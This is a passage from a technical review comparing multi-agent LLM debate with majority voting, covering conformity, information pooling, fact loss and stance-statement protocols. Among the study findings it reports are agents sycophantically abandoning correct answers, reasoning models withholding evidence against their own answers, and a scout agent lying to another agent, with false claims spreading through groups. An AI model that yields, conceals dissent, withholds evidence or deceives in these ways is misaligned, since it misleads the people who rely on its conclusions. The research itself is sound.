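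To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues excluded every pair in which the agent had changed its answer on its own, which left 3,277 pairs. In 960 of them (29.3 percent), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had said. These switches included 349 corrections, 295 corruptions and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer when shown only the peers' answers but switched after reading their reasoning. Corruptions outnumbered corrections in this group, by 166 to 146, so the arguments that persuaded these agents were not reliably good.

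The control has some weaknesses. An agent that keeps its answer once may change it on another attempt, so some of the 960 switches might have happened without peers. The wording of the request also matters. In a separate check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8 percent of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider.

| GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro | Individual accuracy, disputed questions (percent) | Majority vote, all questions (percent) | Tokens per question |
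|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Full discussion used 57 percent more tokens than self-reflection and was exactly as accurate, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 points either way. This rules out a large benefit from peers, but not a very small one.

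### Why better individual answers did not improve the vote

On the disputed questions, the agents gave about 190 more right answers after full discussion than after self-reflection. An extra right answer affects a vote only if it changes which answer has the most support. Correcting the fifth agent makes no difference when four are already right, and a second right answer is often not enough when only one agent is right. But when three agents are right and two are wrong, one agent switching from a right answer to a wrong one can change the result. Compared with self-reflection, full discussion turned 107 wrong majorities into right ones and 107 right majorities into wrong ones.

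Many of the agents that needed correcting also had no peer to learn from. Among the 1,811 pairs in which an agent was wrong at first and kept its answer when reconsidering alone, no peer had the right answer in 891, and most peers had it in only 205.

When at least one peer was right, agents were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. An agent with the right answer usually has more peers on its side than an agent with a wrong one, and support makes any agent less likely to change its answer, so Hao and colleagues reweighted the two groups to have the same mix of support. After seeing only their peers' answers, wrong agents adopted the right answer in 33.1 percent of cases, while right agents adopted a wrong one in 24.4 percent. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates were 40.4 and 32.1 percent.

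In theory, this kind of pull towards the truth lets discussion help, but it did little for an agent that was the only one to be right. Agents whose four peers were all wrong gave up the right answer 68 percent of the time when they saw the peers' answers, and 96 percent of the time when they also saw the reasoning. That figure comes from only 98 cases, all involving agents that had kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone. Sharing full reasoning by default can therefore cause a group to lose the right answer when only one agent has it.

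The rates differ a lot between models. Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek changed 12 percent of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen changed 74 percent. In both models, peers caused nearly equal numbers of corrections and corruptions. The newer models also disagreed less often. The five DeepSeek agents gave different answers on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, so there were few disagreements to resolve through discussion.

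### Small models that lose accuracy by talking

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that peers could do more harm than good. Each group had ten identical agents built from one of three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested the groups on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which collects questions on subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

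All the groups worked for three rounds and finished with a vote. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own last answer. In a third condition, each agent read solutions to unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone makes a difference.

| Accuracy (percent) | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated solutions | Debate's token use relative to self-correction |
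|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 3.4 times |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 2.2 times |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 3.3 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 2.8 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 2.2 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 2.7 times |

Debate never beat self-correction, although with Llama the differences are small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, seeing solutions to other problems helped more than seeing peers' attempts at the same problem. Ministral did worst. On GSM-Hard, its agents abandoned a right answer 70 percent of the time after reading their peers' attempts, and corrected a wrong one only 11 percent of the time. At least one agent had the right answer on 53 percent of the problems, but the group settled on it for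 only 21 percent.

Debate also made the groups look more confident than they should have been. On MMLU-Hard, 82 percent of Qwen agents backed the most common answer after self-correction, compared with 90 percent after debate, even though accuracy was six points lower after debate.

The set-up may have put debate at a disadvantage. To save space, Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each agent only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may not be enough to judge a calculation. They also listed the most confident peers first, which may have given overconfident agents extra influence. When they cut the number of visible peers from nine to two, Qwen still did no better with debate than with self-correction.

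### The case for discussion

The best evidence for discussion over a vote comes from Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each with three copies of one model and three rounds of revision. They define a collapse as a debate in which a majority that was right at first ends up wrong. In the 6,525 debates among open models that they ran themselves, discussion caused 251 collapses but corrected 804 wrong majorities, a gain of 8.5 points over the vote before discussion.

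That vote used only three answers, while the debate made twelve calls, so the extra computation could explain the gain. Li and colleagues followed up with a fairer test. Agents started from the same first answers and made the same number of calls, but some revised after reading their peers' replies and others after reading only their own last reply. Across twelve combinations of model and task, with 2,000 questions in each, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate.

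Much of that lead depends on ties. Three agents can give three different answers, and Li and colleagues counted such ties as wrong. When they instead gave a tie the average credit for picking one of the tied answers at random, revising alone came out between 1.6 points worse and 0.4 points better. The peers helped the agents settle on one answer more than they helped them find a better one. Hao and colleagues found no benefit, perhaps partly because their groups of five have more votes to separate the candidate answers.

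The same thing happens with reasoning models. In all eleven of Li and colleagues' tests with these models, debate with peers produced more right answers than private revision, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The largest gain was with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. On 1,324 difficult mathematics problems, debate raised its accuracy from 87.2 to 92.6 percent, a gain of 71 problems. The counts of collapses and corrections imply that the first vote had no winner on 58 of those 71. A group might therefore get most of the benefit by discussing only the questions on which its first vote is tied, though collecting a few more independent answers could also break many of those ties.

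Discussion doesn't reliably beat voting on hard questions either. On the 198 questions of GPQA, groups of DeepSeek V4 Flash corrected 47 wrong majority answers through discussion and lost 10 right ones, a net gain of 37 over their first vote. Groups of Mistral Small 4 corrected 21 and lost 20 on the same test.

The other common proposal is to mix different models. Li and colleagues tested mixed groups, again comparing debate with a vote over three answers. In a group of Mistral Small 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, debate raised accuracy from 74 to 81 percent on 200 questions. Another group gained three points, and a third gained nothing.

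Ferreira and colleagues ran the stricter comparison with 80 groups of three different models. Debate overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first majorities in mixed groups, compared with 42.9 percent in groups of identical agents, so mixed groups do seem better at correcting themselves. But a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models beat the debate by about one point, because the vote also benefits from the variety. According to *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups of small models only occasionally did better than the best group of identical ones, so a designer should also check whether a group of copies of the strongest member would do as well.

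*HCP-MAD* (2026) tested a staged debate between two different models, with other agents voting on the hard cases. This method scored 54.04 percent on GPQA, compared with 52.53 percent for a simple vote. The difference is three questions if the test used the usual 198.

### Testing discussion on a pilot run

The results depend so much on the model and the task that a small trial is a better guide than any published average. The trial needs questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the group will face.

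1. Collect the agents' separate answers and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on 3 percent of questions, discussion of those questions can't raise accuracy by more than three points.
2. From those same first answers, run the discussion and, separately, the same number of rounds of private reconsideration.
3. Draw enough separate answers for a vote that uses as many tokens as the discussion, using the formula above. For a mixed group, draw them from the same models in the same proportions.
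4. Decide in advance how to score ties, and check that no replies or transcripts were cut off.
5. For each alternative, count the questions that only the discussion got right and those that only the alternative got right.

The number of right answers that discussion loses and the number of wrong answers it corrects matter more than the overall accuracy. In Li and colleagues' trial with the model GLM-4.6, the first vote was right on 152 of 200 questions. Discussion then changed 6 of those right answers to wrong ones and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong answers. Accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 75.5 percent, although the outcome changed on 11 questions.

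By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the difference between corrections and collapses should be more than twice the square root of their sum. For GLM-4.6 the difference is 1 and the threshold is 6.6, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either method. The mixed group that rose from 74 to 81 percent had 19 corrections and 5 collapses. Its difference of 14 exceeds the threshold of 9.8, which would justify going on to the equal-cost vote. Detecting a small gain takes a large trial. For example, if discussion changes the outcome on 5 percent of questions, a trial needs about 2,000 questions for a one-point gain to reach the threshold.

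The counts also indicate when discussion is likely to improve accuracy. If discussion corrects a share k of wrong majorities and loses a share c of right ones, it raises accuracy only when the first vote is right less often than k/(k + c). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this break-even point for individual agents, and it works the same way for majorities. For GLM-4.6, k is 10.4 percent and c is 3.9 percent, so the break-even point is about 73 percent, just below the first vote's accuracy of 76 percent. The same group might gain from discussion on harder questions, but only if k and c stayed the same, which would have to be tested in a second trial on those questions.

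## Getting private evidence into the discussion

Discussion can help most when the agents hold different facts, because one agent can then tell the others something they could not have worked out themselves. Voting can't make up for a missing fact, even with more answers, because agents that lack the fact keep giving the answer that seems right without it. But a fact helps the group only if the agent holding it mentions it, and in most experiments agents rarely do.

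### A small hidden profile

Four agents choose between option A and option B, and every finding counts the same. All four have read a briefing with three findings for A and one for B. Each agent also has a different private finding that favours B. Every agent therefore counts 3 to 2 for A, while the pooled evidence favours B by 5 to 3.

If the agents exchange only verdicts, each of them sees three other votes for A. They all vote sincerely but agree on the wrong answer, and more rounds won't help while the findings for B stay in their notes.

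The table shows what happens if they disclose their findings one at a time. Each cell gives the findings an agent can see for A and for B.

| Disclosed so far | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3–2 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| Agent 1's finding | 3–2 | 3–3 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Agent 2's as well | 3–3 | 3–3 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Agent 3's as well | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–5 |
| Agent 4's as well | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |

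Every agent sees B ahead only once three of the four findings are out. After a single disclosure, nobody does.

Now suppose that agent 4 has two more private findings for B, so that it alone sees B ahead, by 4 to 3. It writes only "I disagree, the answer is B". The others can't tell whether agent 4 has miscounted or knows something they don't. If they reconsider, they count the same findings again and get 3 to 2 for A. In the concert problem, an agent could check an objection by redoing the sum, but here the others have nothing to check until agent 4 names its findings.

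### How often groups find the hidden answer

The design comes from research on people. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that groups often fail to pool what their members know, because discussion favours facts that everyone already has and facts that support members' existing preferences. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only how much unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

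Most AI models tested in 2026 still fail such tasks. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) tested groups of four agents that chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The researchers ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often a majority voted for the option that the hidden facts favoured. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other Claude models. The weaker groups did worse than chance because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent that held all the facts chose correctly in nearly every episode.

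Anthropic points out that an agent must recognize that its private fact is decisive, and the others must then trust that fact over the apparent consensus. Making agents more trusting in general would be risky. In another Anthropic experiment, one of four scouts lied to an agent that relied on their reports, and many models believed the liar too readily.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, which Mansuri and colleagues later reused. In one of its 65 tasks, four village leaders choose a place to evacuate to, and each knows a fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a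 massive fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, where a mudslide blocks the walking trails but not the driveway. None of the four facts is much use by itself, so an agent may see no reason to mention the one it has.

GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks for the benchmark. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 agents on them before any discussion, and kept the 57 tasks that agents got right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with only their own facts. They added three tasks of their own and five from studies of people. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts.

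Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1 percent after discussion, compared with 98.1 percent when given all the facts. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion, and GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning scored 75 points below its full-information score. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Anthropic, however, found that scores rose with general capability, though it tested only its own models.

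Li and colleagues also gave three of the HiddenBench tasks to 24 groups of four people, who had fifteen minutes to chat. Their accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for the model, even though the model did better than people when it had all the facts.

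### Facts that never come out

A group can fail because its agents don't share their facts or because they don't use what the others share. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and forced each agent to put everything it knew into its first message. In another condition, an extra agent called the "secretary" summarized after each round what the others had disclosed.

They also tested a lighter two-stage procedure. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. Nobody tells the agents that they hold different facts.

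| 18 HiddenBench tasks (percent correct) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Secretary's summaries | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Agents nearly always used the facts they could see, so most of the failure came from agents not sharing them. The same procedures might produce smaller gains elsewhere, because Gemini-2.5-Flash had scored 55.0 percent after ordinary discussion of all 65 tasks, far above its 17.3 percent here.

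Weaker measures helped less. In tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, accuracy was 36.7 percent when agents were told that others might hold different information, and 46.7 percent when they were told to share everything. Longer discussion improved accuracy up to 15 rounds, but accuracy fell at 20. Discussion helped larger groups less, adding 35 points with three agents and less than one point with seven, although the figure for seven is based on only five tasks.

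Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran ordinary two-round discussions of HiddenBench tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, and searched the messages for the private facts. Agents had stated only 1.7 percent of them in full. The share they conveyed is probably higher, because the search matched text and would have missed loose paraphrases, but the outcomes suggest that it was still small. A fresh copy of the model chose correctly 89.7 percent of the time when given all the facts and 35.9 percent with no transcript. After reading the whole transcript, it scored only 25.6 percent, presumably because the agents had mostly repeated the misleading shared facts.

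Mansuri and colleagues also found that their reasoning models tended to disclose evidence for their own answer but withheld findings that pointed to the right one. This differs from withholding an answer, which the critical withholding rate measures, because an agent can state its honest answer in every round without disclosing the finding that would overturn it.

In their hiring task, this can leave all five agents favouring the weaker candidate. Suppose that none of the agents is informed, so each prefers the weaker candidate although two of its three private findings favour the stronger. Each agent discloses one finding. If each discloses the finding that supports its choice, every agent sees the weaker candidate ahead by 8 to 3. If each discloses a finding against its choice, every agent sees the stronger candidate ahead by 7 to 4. All the findings are true in both cases, and the full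 count is 11 to 8 for the stronger candidate.

Mansuri and colleagues split a group's accuracy into two rates. The pooling rate is the share of rounds in which the shared evidence is enough to determine the right answer. The utilization rate is how often the group answers correctly in those rounds. Groups almost never succeeded without enough shared evidence, so accuracy is roughly the product of the two rates. A hypothetical group with a pooling rate of 80 percent and a utilization rate of 60 percent would be right about 48 percent of the time. If pooling fell to 40 percent, even a utilization rate of 95 percent would make the group right only about 38 percent of the time.

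GPT-4o-mini pooled more private evidence than the reasoning models did but used less of what it pooled. Although it was the weaker model, it gained more from discussion.

### Facts that drop out again

A fact can also reach the discussion and then disappear from it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this across 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 contested issues in the news. GPT-5 broke the background of each case into short, checkable statements, merged those that overlapped, and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent received some of the statements and an assigned yes-or-no position. The agents then talked for three rounds, either with everyone hearing everyone or with messages passing along a chain or a tree.

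After each round, a language model checked which of the original statements still appeared in the agents' latest messages. Retention is the number of statements found both at the start and in those messages, divided by the number found in either. If the agents started with ten critical facts and the latest messages contain four of them and no others, retention is 0.4.

Before the debate, groups retained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, they had lost between 22 and 72 percent of them, depending on the model, the topic and the arrangement. In fully connected GPT-4.1 groups discussing news, retention fell to 66 percent after one round, 44 percent after two and 32 percent after three. GPT-4.1 agents that went through three rounds without hearing from each other lost 19 percent, so most of the loss came with interaction, not from rewriting alone.

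A fact counts as lost under this measure if no agent repeats it in the latest round, even if one stated it earlier, so some of the loss may be harmless summarizing. But the surviving facts were more general than the lost ones, and GPT-5 judged that what remained after three rounds would mislead a reader about the original issue in 65 percent of the moral cases and 58 percent of the news cases. The labels are also imperfect, because human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were critical.

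Wan and colleagues then tested groups of agents on dilemmas that had a clear answer and that a single model judged correctly when given the full background. The groups got 19 percent of them wrong. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the lost facts, but the agents had also started with partial information and assigned positions, either of which could have caused some of the errors.

Prompting agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely changed the number of facts that survived the discussion. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 percent of the critical facts on news issues, compared with 36 percent for a mix of three GPT versions. This difference may be due to two of the models dropping fewer facts, rather than to the variety of models. In groups of their own, the three models kept 32, 65 and 72 percent, an average of 56.

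### A procedure for pooling facts

These results suggest a procedure in which agents share their facts before they argue about answers. Researchers have tested some of its steps, but not the whole procedure.

1. **Each agent lists its facts before it gives an answer.** Li and colleagues tested this in its strictest form, forced disclosure, and it produced their largest gains. Agents usually don't know which of their facts are private, so they should list all of them and let the controlling program remove duplicates. Merely asking for evidence first is less dependable. In Imel and colleagues' discussions, it raised the accuracy of a reader of the transcript by 31 points with Llama 3.1 8B and made no detectable difference with Qwen2.5-7B.

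2. **Each agent begins with the facts that count against its own answer.** None of these studies tested this step alone. The exchange-then-decide procedure comes closest, since it asks for a reason against the leading option, but it changes several things at once. The rule should set only the order of disclosure. Sometimes the private facts are the misleading ones, and a group that disclosed nothing but contrary facts could then talk itself out of the right answer.

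3. **The program copies each fact, word for word, into a record that agents can add to but not edit.** Mansuri and colleagues' agents had such a board, but no group worked without one for comparison. Wan and colleagues propose a shared ledger only as future work. Imel and colleagues provide indirect evidence from scripted discussions in which every fact came out. Llama chose correctly 72.6 percent of the time from the full list of facts and 58.7 percent from a summary written by the model. For Qwen the figures were 73.1 and 72.0 percent. The summaries also had a length limit, which accounts for some of the difference.

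4. **The record lists each fact once and does not show how many agents hold it.** Imel and colleagues tested this on 480 tasks in which they varied who held the helpful and the misleading facts. Readers gave extra weight to facts that carried several agents' names, even though the experimenters had simply handed those facts to everyone. When the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. With the arrangement reversed, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points. The number of holders is real evidence only if the agents found the fact independently.

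5. **When messages become repetitive, the program asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned.** Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested this as part of a controller that chooses the next speaker and what to ask. On HiddenBench tasks, its rule-based version averaged 83 percent over 12 models, compared with 26 percent when agents spoke in a fixed order.

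Babu and colleagues also removed the controller's four moves one at a time. Accuracy fell most without the move that calls on quiet agents, and substantially without the request for new evidence. Challenging the leading answer mattered less. Asking a dissenter to explain its disagreement mattered least and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy. Dissent helps human groups with hidden profiles, but here accuracy depended more on asking agents directly for facts. The controller also tried out alternative moves before choosing one, so extra computation may explain part of its lead over fixed turns.

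When the record has to be short, the choice of which facts to keep can help or hurt the decision. In Imel and colleagues' tasks, keeping the rarest facts first gave 90 to 97 percent accuracy when the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but only 18 to 40 percent when the helpful facts were shared and the misleading ones private. Keeping the facts relevant to the decision did better on average, but it can't screen out misleading facts, which are relevant too. For example, one supplier in their tasks passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are true and relevant, and a record that keeps only one can change the decision.

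A designer who can give one agent all the facts may not need a discussion, since single agents did well with full information. The procedure is more useful when the facts don't fit in one prompt, when some are confidential, or when agents discover them as they work. In Babu and colleagues' study, groups did beat single agents that had full information by 13 points on average, but mainly because the smaller models used a complete list of facts poorly.

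Pooling also spreads false facts. Wan and colleagues gave one agent in each GPT-4.1 group a false claim about a news story and a matching position. The claim appeared in 59 percent of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognized all of these claims as false when it had the whole article. A permanent record would preserve false claims as reliably as true ones, so the program should also store each fact's source and check the fact against it before the agents rely on it.

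## Stating agreement or disagreement before revising

Agents that have the same facts can still reach different answers, so they have to judge each other's reasoning. In the basic debate loop, an agent can give in without ever saying that it disagreed. An agent that made a mistake sees the other agents' answers, but they don't have to tell it which step was wrong. Stance statements address both problems by requiring agents to respond to particular peers before revising.

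### The procedure

1. Each agent answers the question alone, and the controlling program stores the answer with its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the answer of one named peer.
3. It picks a specific claim in that answer, such as one step of a calculation, and states whether it agrees or disagrees with it.
4. It gives a reason that the peer can check.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for its other peers, each agent receives the statements addressed to it. Only then does it revise its answer or decide to keep it.

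The program can compare an agent's stored answer with its later statements. If an agent first answered 75 and then states that it agrees with a peer's 80, either it has changed its mind or it is withholding its disagreement, and a private query can help tell which. Stating agreement or disagreement before revising also lets peers read an agent's objection before their first revision, rather than one round later as in the basic loop.

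Step 3 applies to a claim rather than a whole answer, because two agents can reach the same answer through different mistakes, or share a conclusion but disagree about the reasons for it.

### One problem, two instructions

An invented example shows what the procedure changes. A shop raises the price of an 80-dollar coat by 25 percent, then cuts the new price by 25 percent. What does the coat cost now? The 20-dollar rise makes the price 100 dollars, and the cut is 25 percent of that, so the coat costs 75 dollars.

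Three agents answer a question separately, and only agent A is right. The program then shows each agent the other two answers and prompts it to update its own.

| Agent | First answer | Message after "update your answer" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75. The price rises by 20 to 100, then falls by 25. | Both other agents get 80. Equal percentages up and down cancel out, so I update my answer to 80. |
| B | 80. A rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. | Agent C's calculation confirms that the changes cancel out. My answer is still 80. |
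| C | 80. A quarter of 80 is 20, and 80 + 20 − 20 = 80. | Agent B gets the same result. My answer is still 80. |

The group agrees on 80. Nobody has mentioned that the second percentage applies to a different price, and the messages contain no trace of a disagreement.

With stance statements, the same three first answers lead to six short messages before anyone revises.

| From | To | Stance | Claim | Reason |
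|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Disagree | The rise and the cut cancel out | The rise is a quarter of 80, but the cut is a quarter of 100, so the cut is larger. |
| A | C | Disagree | The shop takes off 20 | 20 is a quarter of the old price. The cut applies to the new price, so it is 25. |
| B | A | Disagree | The coat ends up at 75 | The same percentage up and down should lead back to 80. |
| B | C | Agree | 80 + 20 − 20 = 80 | The shop takes off the amount it added. |
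| C | A | Disagree | The cut is 25 dollars | 25 percent was 20 dollars in the first step. |
| C | B | Agree | The changes cancel out | My calculation also leads back to 80. |

The agents then revise:

- A keeps 75, because both objections treat a quarter of 80 and a quarter of 100 as the same amount.
- B changes to 75, because A has shown that the two percentages apply to different prices.
- C changes to 75, because the problem says that the cut applies to the new price.

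Four of the six statements were wrong, including both agreements. A count of the stances would have favoured 80. The two corrections came from the reasons, which B and C could check against the question.

The format doesn't guarantee this outcome. A could still have given in at the last step, or written "agree" to both peers while its private answer was still 75. A stance statement is honest dissent only if it matches the agent's private answer, and the format can't enforce that, but it does give each agent an occasion to object.

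Ordinary prompts often give agents no occasion to state agreement or disagreement before revising. Hao and colleagues found that when only one agent had the right answer, it almost always gave that answer up after reading four wrong solutions from its peers. Their prompt listed the peers' answers and reasoning and asked for a new answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, but it did not ask the agent to comment on anything it had read.

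### The one-word tag

The simplest stance format is a single word. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes consensus methods in which each agent has to agree or disagree with the statement before it. *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for running such discussions, can end them once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agree. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), the prompt shows an agent the group's final answer and asks for the exact word "AGREE" to confirm it or "DISAGREE" to challenge it.

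These tags determine when the program stops, but they don't show a mistaken agent what it got wrong. In the coat example, B and C would both write AGREE after reading each other's answers. With a threshold of one half, two agreements out of three would end the discussion with 80 as the answer before B or C had addressed A's objection.

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, ran two systems that come close to testing the effect of stating agreement or disagreement. In both, three copies of one model answered separately, read all the answers and revised. In one system, each agent also had to add "AGREE" or "DISAGREE" to its response, and the discussion ended once half of them agreed. The other system had no such tag, ran for three rounds and ended with a vote. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and its programming version on mathematics, general questions and reasoning about code. The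 two systems' accuracy differed by 1.3 points or less in all six combinations of model and task, and each system scored higher in three.

The tag did not make agents engage with each other more. Chun and Ahmed had GPT-4o label every sentence of the discussions, with one label for direct references to another agent's answer or reasoning. On mathematics, 29.8 percent of the programming model's responses contained such a reference with the tag and 30.1 percent without it. For the standard model on general questions, both figures were below 0.2 percent. A third system, which assigned one agent to criticize another's solution, produced references in 21 to 50 percent of responses. Agents could evidently write "AGREE" without discussing anything. The comparison isn't clean, because the two systems also stopped at different times and chose their final answers differently.

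Chun and Ahmed also tried to measure the effect of the references by masking them before other agents read them, but the results are hard to believe. For the standard model on general questions, masking references in the tagged system appeared to lower accuracy by 31 points. Fewer than one response in a thousand contained a reference to mask, so something else must have caused most of that drop. In other settings, masking raised accuracy by as much as 26 points.

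### Reflect, critique and refine

A fuller format makes the agent justify itself before it changes its answer. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) presents it as a way to produce better debates for training a single model. An agent first looks for errors in its own reasoning, then criticizes the solutions of exactly two peers, and then refines its answer. If the answer changes, the new reasoning must contain at least one step that no agent has written before. This rule should make it harder for an agent to copy a peer.

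The printed prompts are looser than this description. They instruct the agent to analyse all the solutions, including its own, for errors, and then to explain why it is defending its answer, correcting it or adopting a peer's. They don't include the limit of two peers or the new step. The agent also writes its critique and its revised answer in one message, so its peers can't use the critique until the next round.

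Srivastava and colleagues compared their prompt with Du and colleagues' original on eight models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4o. They report average gains of 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on GSM-Plus (a harder variant of GSM8K), and 0.7 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). However, the original prompt's scores in this comparison are nearly the same as those an appendix lists for it with only two agents, so the comparison may have set three agents with the new prompt against two with the old one.

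They also list the results of a vote over three separate answers, which six of the models took part in. Averaged over those six, the comparison looks like this:

| Average of six models (percent correct) | Original debate prompt | Reflect, critique, refine | Vote over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.9 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| GSM-Plus | 55.6 | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.2 | 78.0 | 77.0 |

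On GSM8K, the new prompt only catches up with the vote. On GSM-Plus, it beats the vote by 2.7 points, but the debate uses more calls whenever the agents disagree at first.

On GSM-Plus, the prompt reduced what Srivastava and colleagues call the sycophancy rate from 0.28 to 0.13. They describe sycophancy as abandoning a right answer for a peer's confident wrong one, but their counts seem to include other kinds of yielding. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,221 questions, the sycophancy rate corresponds to about 460 cases, but agents changed only 85 right answers to wrong ones. The lower rate on GSM-Plus therefore suggests that agents yielded less often, but it doesn't show how many right answers the prompt kept them from abandoning.

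### One-to-one advice before each revision

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, October 2026) introduces TrueMAD, the method closest to the full procedure. After the agents have shared their answers, each agent writes a separate message to every other agent. The writer sees the question, its own answer and the recipient's answer. Its message may support the recipient's answer, rebut a specific error, refine an incomplete argument or ask a question. The recipient then sees all the answers and the advice addressed to it, and revises its own answer, but it is free to reject the advice. TrueMAD doesn't require an explicit "agree" or "disagree", so the stance is only implied in the text.

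In the main experiments, four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, answered separately in the first round and revised their answers in four more rounds. Bao and colleagues ran the experiments three times, with different random seeds, on three sets of questions: 90 problems from AIME, a set of competitions for American high-school students; 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond; and 200 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions.

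The prompt for ordinary debate ended with "update your answer". A control condition changed only this prompt. Agents had to evaluate the others' answers, provide "support, counterarguments, or further questions" and update their own if needed, all in one message.

| Vote accuracy (percent, ± spread over three runs) | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.63 ± 2.57 | 52.86 ± 1.27 | 76.50 ± 1.32 |
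| Changed prompt only | 30.00 ± 2.94 | 54.71 ± 1.77 | 76.83 ± 0.76 |
| TrueMAD | 34.81 ± 1.70 | 56.73 ± 0.29 | 78.00 ± 0.87 |

TrueMAD beat ordinary debate by 5.2 points on AIME (about five questions per run), 3.9 on GPQA-Diamond (about eight) and 1.5 on TruthfulQA (about three). The TruthfulQA gain is barely larger than the spread between runs of ordinary debate, so it could easily be chance. The changed prompt alone produced almost half of the gain on GPQA-Diamond but hardly any of the gain on AIME.

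Bao and colleagues added the same advice stage to a debate in which the four agents used different methods of reasoning. Vote accuracy rose by 4.8 points on AIME, 4.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 3.2 on TruthfulQA. On AIME, advice also raised accuracy from 62.9 to 67.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 24.0 to 27.7 percent for Qwen3-32B.

### Advice or extra computation

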